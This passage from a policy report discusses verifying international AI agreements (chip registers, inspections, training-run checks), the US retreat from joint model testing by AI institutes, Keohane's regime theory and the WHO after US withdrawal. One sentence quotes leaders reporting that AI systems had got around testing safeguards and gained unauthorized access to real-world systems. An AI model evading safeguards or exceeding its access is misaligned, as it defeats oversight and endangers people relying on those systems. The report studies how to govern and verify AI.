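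Random checks of the register could work well. Suppose a company has secretly moved 5 per cent of its registered chips elsewhere. If inspectors look for 60 chips chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. The agency could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within five thousandths of a second cannot be more than 500 kilometres away. Neither method would find a chip that nobody had registered, which is the problem inspectors had in Iraq.

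Belfield answers common criticisms of the nuclear comparison. One is that governments do not agree on the danger, and he replies that evaluations will produce the evidence. The events of 2026 only partly support him, since test results have alarmed many governments but have not persuaded the US government to accept international control. Another criticism is that AI is intangible software, and he replies that training it requires enormous amounts of equipment and energy. That is a good answer for training, but not for copying a finished model. He also acknowledges that the plan would be much less useful if developers found ways to train powerful models with far less computing power, or across many scattered sites.

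Other critics say that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that it is a success by most assessments and that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. Membership is weak evidence of success, though, because India, Pakistan and Israel are all members and have nuclear weapons.

The proposal's downsides include smuggling, resentment among countries that cannot get chips, and worse relations with China. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin with American allies and without China. In that case it could raise standards among its members, but it would be inspecting the countries that worry the US government least.

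Companies may resist as well. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, and AI developers have at least as much to protect.

### What technology can verify in 2026

Researchers are still working out which checks are possible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes AI verification as a new research field. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways of verifying and enforcing agreements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers limits on research, which may need far fewer chips than a full training run. The table below also draws on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) and the 2024 study of verification methods.

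| Method | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Whether the chips and monitoring equipment match the company's declaration | Takes many staff and cannot be continuous |
| Recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips | Raw evidence of how declared chips were used | Does not cover undeclared chips |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether the developer trained the model as it claimed | Inspectors need access to closely guarded data and code |
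| Tracking chips by location | Whether chips are where their owner says | Needs agreement on how manufacturers build the chips |
| Financial records | Spending that does not fit declared projects | Bank secrecy, and many purchases have innocent uses |
| Whistleblowers | Where inspectors should look and what a suspicious payment was for | Depends on insiders who are willing to take the risk |

Visits are the most practical of these methods today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as ready to use, but it cites an assessment by Miles Brundage and colleagues that the most demanding audits are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". These audits would combine short-notice visits with destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring designed to catch deliberate deception. The leaders behind the Call for Control asked the UN to explore an institution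 that could enable verification, but it would not yet have reliable tools for detecting secret training.

Suppose two rivals promise that their models will never help to launch a first strike. Testers can find out whether a model is able to help, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that current evaluations cannot measure whether it would, and that they would probably fail against a government trying to deceive the testers. If the developer allowed it, repeating part of the training might show whether the model had been trained to follow the agreed rules.

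The methods work better together. An employee might report that a company has a second data centre, bank records might show who paid for it, and inspectors would then know which building to ask to visit. A government that wanted stronger checks could start by protecting employees who report a breach, which it could do under its own law without a rival's agreement.

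## Keeping the agreement when a leading government changes its policy

Inspections and published ratings can catch a government that cheats on an agreement, but they do little when a government openly loses interest in it. Donald Trump returned to the US presidency on 20 January 2025, two months after President Biden's officials hosted the Network's founding meeting in San Francisco. The new administration wanted fewer rules for AI and distrusted international bodies. The Network is still operating almost two years later, so its record can show how much cooperation on evaluation depends on the country with the strongest developers.

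### From Paris to San Diego

At a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, about 60 countries endorsed a non-binding statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it. According to eWeek's *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration*, Vice President JD Vance complained of "excessive regulation" in Europe and asked for international rules that would "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it". By contrast, TVC News' *U.S. pushes for less AI regulation at Paris Summit* (2025) quoted a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer as saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Jackson (2025), in *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*, reported that a British minister denied that Britain had refused in order to side with Washington.

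Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter that the new name better reflected the institute's work on weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. According to NIST, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to write guidelines for securing AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards.

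Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that Britain turned away from AI safety to align itself with the new American priorities. That is possible, but Britain dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name four months before the United States did. The article also claims that both institutes now deal only with security risks, but CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 measured the model's general capabilities as well.

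In July 2025 the Network published its third joint test, in which no American institute took part. In December, CAISI hosted the other members in San Diego, where the group dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took on the new role of coordinator. The UK government attributed the name change to the group's "evolving priorities" and did not say who had proposed it. By then the two members with the most testing experience had removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes, and a name based on measurement was probably easier for American officials to defend at home.

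The United States made a similar change at home. In 2026 NIST removed "Safety Institute" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations and widened its remit to include AI adoption and innovation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reported that one of the consortium's six task groups still works on chemical and biological security. This suggests that names matter, because officials kept at least some of the old subjects under a title that suited the new policy.

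### Did the United States withdraw from joint testing?

Rost (2026) wrote in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the Network had frayed as the United States "withdrew from joint testing commitments". Rost cites the AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), which responds to the British institute's change of name in February 2025, five months before the Network published the test the Americans missed. The word "commitments" is also doubtful, because the Seoul Statement did not oblige anyone to take part in a joint test.

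The American role shrank, and the decline may have begun before the new administration had much influence. The United States had helped to lead the first test. In the second, the only American contribution that Adan and colleagues recorded was input to the analysis of the cyber results, and they rated the evidence for it as low. Vij and colleagues left the United States off the title page of their report on the multilingual part. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources also left it off the list of participants on a page first published on 10 February 2025. Trump had been in office for only three weeks by then, so some of the preparation probably took place under Biden.

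UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants in the third test and gives no reason for the absence of the tenth, the United States. The change in American policy may explain it. Disruption may also explain it, because Korea AISI had noted that the work would run from April to July 2025, and the American institute received its new name and mission in the middle of that period. The Australian Department of Industry (2025) lists the United States among the countries whose representatives met in Vancouver that July, when the Network published the results, so the United States was not boycotting the group.

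American officials also kept working with the other members in San Diego, on the 2026 guidance, and in the test of Kimi K3. In February 2026 NIST credited CAISI with founding the Network, which a government preparing to leave would have little reason to do. The record supports a narrower claim than Rost's, that the United States became less involved in the joint tests but remained a member and kept influencing the methods. The Network has not published a fourth test, so nobody can tell whether the absence was a lasting policy.

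### The American position in autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that he compared warnings about AI to exaggerated predictions about global warming. He accepted that AI, like every major new technology, brought challenges, but days earlier he had promised not to let unjustified fears destroy the industry. Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight.

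In autumn 2026 France, which chaired the G7 that year, proposed a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that she had held two ministerial meetings on the proposal, in September and October. The United States would not join the other six countries in a statement and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relayed a Politico Europe report. France could publish only a summary in its own name, on 20 October, and planned to resume the talks in December.

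The administration still took part in discussions. Treasury Secretary Bessent joined the Paris talks of 9 November remotely, according to AWP's *KI-Risiken*. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that the participants had agreed on the need for an international framework. Whatever Bessent's own view, Trump again opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI when he spoke in Shenzhen ten days later, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. He also said that parts of the technology were harmful and needed careful management.

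The administration objects to giving other governments a say, but it has been willing to hold back dangerous models at home. While GPT-5.6 was on hold in June 2026, officials approved customers for the preview one by one. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called this the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing system for frontier models.

The US government has reasonable grounds for acting alone. It has legal authority over most of the leading developers and holds secret knowledge about weapons that it can share with few allies. It can also act within days, while seven governments may need months to agree on a procedure. A White House official told Politico Europe that the French proposal was vague and could create unnecessary bureaucracy. The proposed group would have overlapped with the Network, which already includes five of the G7 countries and the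 EU.

Governments that want common rules answer that American controls mainly protect Americans. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron welcomed US officials' recognition of the danger of frontier models but called their ban on foreign users "strictly nationalist", according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He also warned that American companies could lose value if their government could cut off foreign customers at will, and he promised more money for French developers as insurance. The leaders behind the Call for Control answered the charge of exaggerated fears by citing events that had already happened. In a statement quoted by Karadeglija, they said that AI systems had been getting around testing safeguards and "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that the governments with the most capable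 AI had the greatest responsibility to talk to one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union had done during the Cold War.

The complaint about bureaucracy is partly valid for a new G7 group, but much less so for the Network, which has hardly any bureaucracy. An American test is of little use to a hospital in Kenya or Canada unless the US government shares the result, and it has become less likely to do so since its institute stopped publishing research.

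### What changed after January 2025

| | Before | Since | Possible causes other than US policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Ten | The same ten | |
| Output | One joint test published, a second in preparation | Two more joint tests, a list of points of consensus, one guidance document | Members wanted to write down what the tests had taught them |
| Subject matter | Public benchmarks, under a name that included "safety" | Safeguards, fraud, data leaks and cyberattacks, under a name that refers to measurement | Britain's own turn to security; models that were better at cyberattacks |
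| Access to new American models | British and American institutes tested some before release | Continued until September 2026, stopped for several weeks, then resumed | More dangerous models, which any US government might have wanted to test first |

Membership is the easiest item to judge, and it did not change. However, members of the Network are obliged to do almost nothing, so continued membership is weak evidence of commitment.

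The Network remained productive at first after the United States stepped back. The third joint test, which the Americans missed, was the largest so far, according to UK AISI. Joint tests stopped after that, when members turned to written guidance with close American involvement. American policy may have contributed to the halt by making it harder to agree on what to test next, but no published evidence shows this.

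The members' work has changed less than the new name suggests. They were already preparing tests of safeguards and cyberattacks when Trump took office, and their 2026 guidance applies to many kinds of automated tests. Political language about safety has faded, however. Ministers in Seoul promised in 2024 to cooperate on AI safety, but after the San Diego meeting the British government spoke mostly of trust, adoption and growth.

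American policy did the most damage to model access, but only after Trump had been president for 19 months. By then models had become much better at cyberattacks, and a different president might also have insisted on testing them first. It is impossible to know whether that president would have kept a close ally waiting in the same way.

### Keohane's argument

In the 1970s and early 1980s, many scholars believed that international cooperation needed a hegemon, a country strong enough to set the rules and bear much of the cost. The United States had played that role after 1945, but its share of the world economy was falling, so these scholars expected the arrangements it had built for trade, money and oil to decay. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane agreed that a dominant power makes such arrangements easier to create, but argued that other countries may be able to keep them going.

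His explanation starts with three reasons governments fail to make deals that would benefit them all. Bargaining takes time and money. Each government knows more about its own intentions and abilities than its partners do, much as the seller of a used car knows more about its faults than the buyer. And a government has less to lose by cheating if it doesn't expect to deal with the others again. A regime reduces all three problems. Officials negotiate in an existing forum under familiar rules, they regularly receive information about one another's governments, and a government that breaks one promise damages its chances of making the next deal.

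Maintaining a regime also costs less than building one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of governments spent 8 units to set up a testing network, which costs 1 unit a year to run and gives them 4 units of benefit a year. If the strongest member stops contributing and the benefit to the others falls to 2 units a year, they still gain 1 unit a year by continuing. They would let the network close only if the yearly benefit fell below the yearly running cost. If the network did not exist, they would have to spend 8 units to gain 1 a year, and would probably not build it.

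Keohane tested the idea on the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974. The agency did little to stop them from bidding against one another for oil in 1979, when the Iranian revolution disrupted supplies. When war between Iran and Iraq cut supplies again in 1980, the agency helped persuade governments and companies to use their stocks instead of rushing to buy. This modestly supports the idea, though the stocks were also much larger by then.

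Susan Strange objected in 1987 that the United States had not lost its dominance. If she was right, the survival of American-built regimes did not show whether they could outlast American power. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that Keohane had overlooked how much governments care about whether a partner gains more than they do. John Mearsheimer went further in 1994, claiming that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states and have little effect of their own.

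Grieco's objection applies mainly to cooperation between Washington and Beijing. Within the Network, Britain has little reason to fear that Kenya will benefit more than it does from a common protocol. Mearsheimer's objection explains why the members agreed on so little that binds the United States, but not why nine of them completed the largest joint test without it.

Strange's point is the most troublesome for AI. Keohane asked what happens when a leading country becomes weaker, but the United States is still the strongest country in AI and has changed its policy. A weakened country can no longer support cooperation, but a strong one that has lost interest can also obstruct the others, as Washington did when it asked developers to withhold models from AISI. Keohane's argument also requires governments to have common interests. It explains why the other members have reason to keep a useful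 forum open, but it doesn't apply to a government that sees no value in the forum's work.

### The World Health Organization without the United States

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, lost its most powerful member when the United States left on 22 January 2026. Trump had ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office, citing the agency's handling of Covid-19 and the size of American payments. Under the terms Congress set when it approved membership in 1948, the United States had to give a year's notice and pay what it owed for the current financial year. It left about 260 million dollars of dues unpaid, according to the WHO.

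The United States had provided roughly a sixth of the WHO's money. In May 2025 the remaining members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20 per cent, and China promised 500 million dollars over five years. These contributions did not fill the gap, partly because other donors were also cutting aid. The WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from 5.3 billion dollars to 4.2 billion and expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff.

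Some programmes relied on US funding far more than the overall share suggests. The United States had been the only funder of a worldwide network of more than 700 laboratories that test for measles and rubella. Running it cost about 8 million dollars a year, a small sum for most rich governments, yet in March 2025 the WHO warned that the network might soon shut down.

The WHO began losing information from the United States before the withdrawal took effect. In January 2025 American officials told staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to stop working with the WHO immediately. A few weeks later a WHO spokesman said it had become difficult to learn about bird flu in the United States because the usual contacts had been cut off.

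Other technical work continued. In February 2025 the WHO brought experts to London for one of its twice-yearly meetings to choose strains for the next flu vaccine. CDC scientists took part by video despite the order, and the following month American regulators chose the same strains the WHO had recommended. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 without the United States, but left its most disputed part, on sharing samples and vaccines, for later negotiation. California joined the WHO's network for responding to outbreaks in the same month that the United States left the WHO.

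So far this fits Keohane's argument fairly well. The other members kept an organisation they found useful and paid somewhat more for it, but it does less than before. However, the withdrawal took effect less than a year ago. The WHO also had nearly eight decades of history, a constitution and thousands of staff to help it survive, and the Network has none of these.

A more important difference for AI is access to what is being studied. Flu viruses circulate everywhere, so laboratories in London, Melbourne and Tokyo can study them without American help. If the United States left the Network, the other nine members could still write common methods and test models with public weights, but they could not replace early access to models that only American companies have.

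### Safeguards against a change of policy

While all member governments still want to cooperate, they can prepare for one of them to lose interest. None of the following measures can guarantee access to models, but each would leave the remaining members better equipped to continue.

Leadership should rotate. Britain took over as coordinator without announcing an end date, so the Network now depends on British politics much as it once depended on American politics. Members could set a two-year term and elect a deputy from another region, who would take over if the coordinator's government stopped doing the job. But rotation may pass the role to an institute with too few staff or to a government that has lost interest. A small permanent secretariat would help with staffing, and a majority of members should be able to skip an unwilling government.

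Funding should come from several members. If one government pays a share s of a joint fund and then leaves, the others must raise their own contributions by:

s / (1 − s)

If a government that pays a tenth of a budget stops paying, the others must contribute 11 per cent more to replace its money, and if it pays half, they must double their contributions. At the WHO, replacing an American share of a sixth would have required the other members to pay 20 per cent more. The members agreed to that increase, but only in their compulsory dues, which make up a minority of the budget. The measles laboratories show that a limit on each country's share should also apply to every programme separately. If one government pays for all the computing in a joint test and then withdraws, no other government has an existing contribution to increase. For AI institutes, this would mean sharing the cost of cloud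 computing and keeping at least two institutes able to run each important test.

Ties between agencies can survive quarrels between their governments, as the joint test of Kimi K3 showed. Staff exchanges and regular technical calls strengthen these ties by giving specialists their own reasons to stay in touch. But the order to the CDC shows that a government can cut off an agency's contacts in a day. Institutes should therefore spread their contacts across several partners, including universities and state governments, and should not depend on one foreign colleague for essential knowledge.

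Published methods are harder for a government to withdraw. Rost noted that Inspect, AISI's testing software, would remain available if the institute closed because anyone may use it, though software alone gives nobody the authority to act on a result. The Network's other members could also keep using the American document behind its guidance, even if CAISI's successor never wrote another. A member could give copies of tests that are too dangerous to publish to two other institutes with the necessary security clearances, and agree that they may keep running the tests if it leaves. The copies would become less useful within months unless someone updated them.

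A notice period gives the other members time to adjust, and sometimes lets a government change its mind. Trump first gave notice of leaving the WHO in July 2020, but the withdrawal would have taken a year, so President Biden could cancel it when he took office the following January. The United States did leave in 2026 under the same rule, after a twelve-month notice period with no election in it. The rule also did not keep information flowing during those months, so an AI agreement should state that a government must keep sharing results until the day it leaves.

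Twelve months' notice would suit membership and funding. Access to models needs much shorter notice, which governments could promise to give in writing whenever they ask a developer to withhold a model. Neither rule would have applied to the joint test of July 2025, because the United States never announced that it was leaving anything. To deal with unannounced absences, members could confirm before each joint test whether they will take part and which tasks they will do. A government could still decline without giving a reason, but the others would know early enough to find another institute to do the work.
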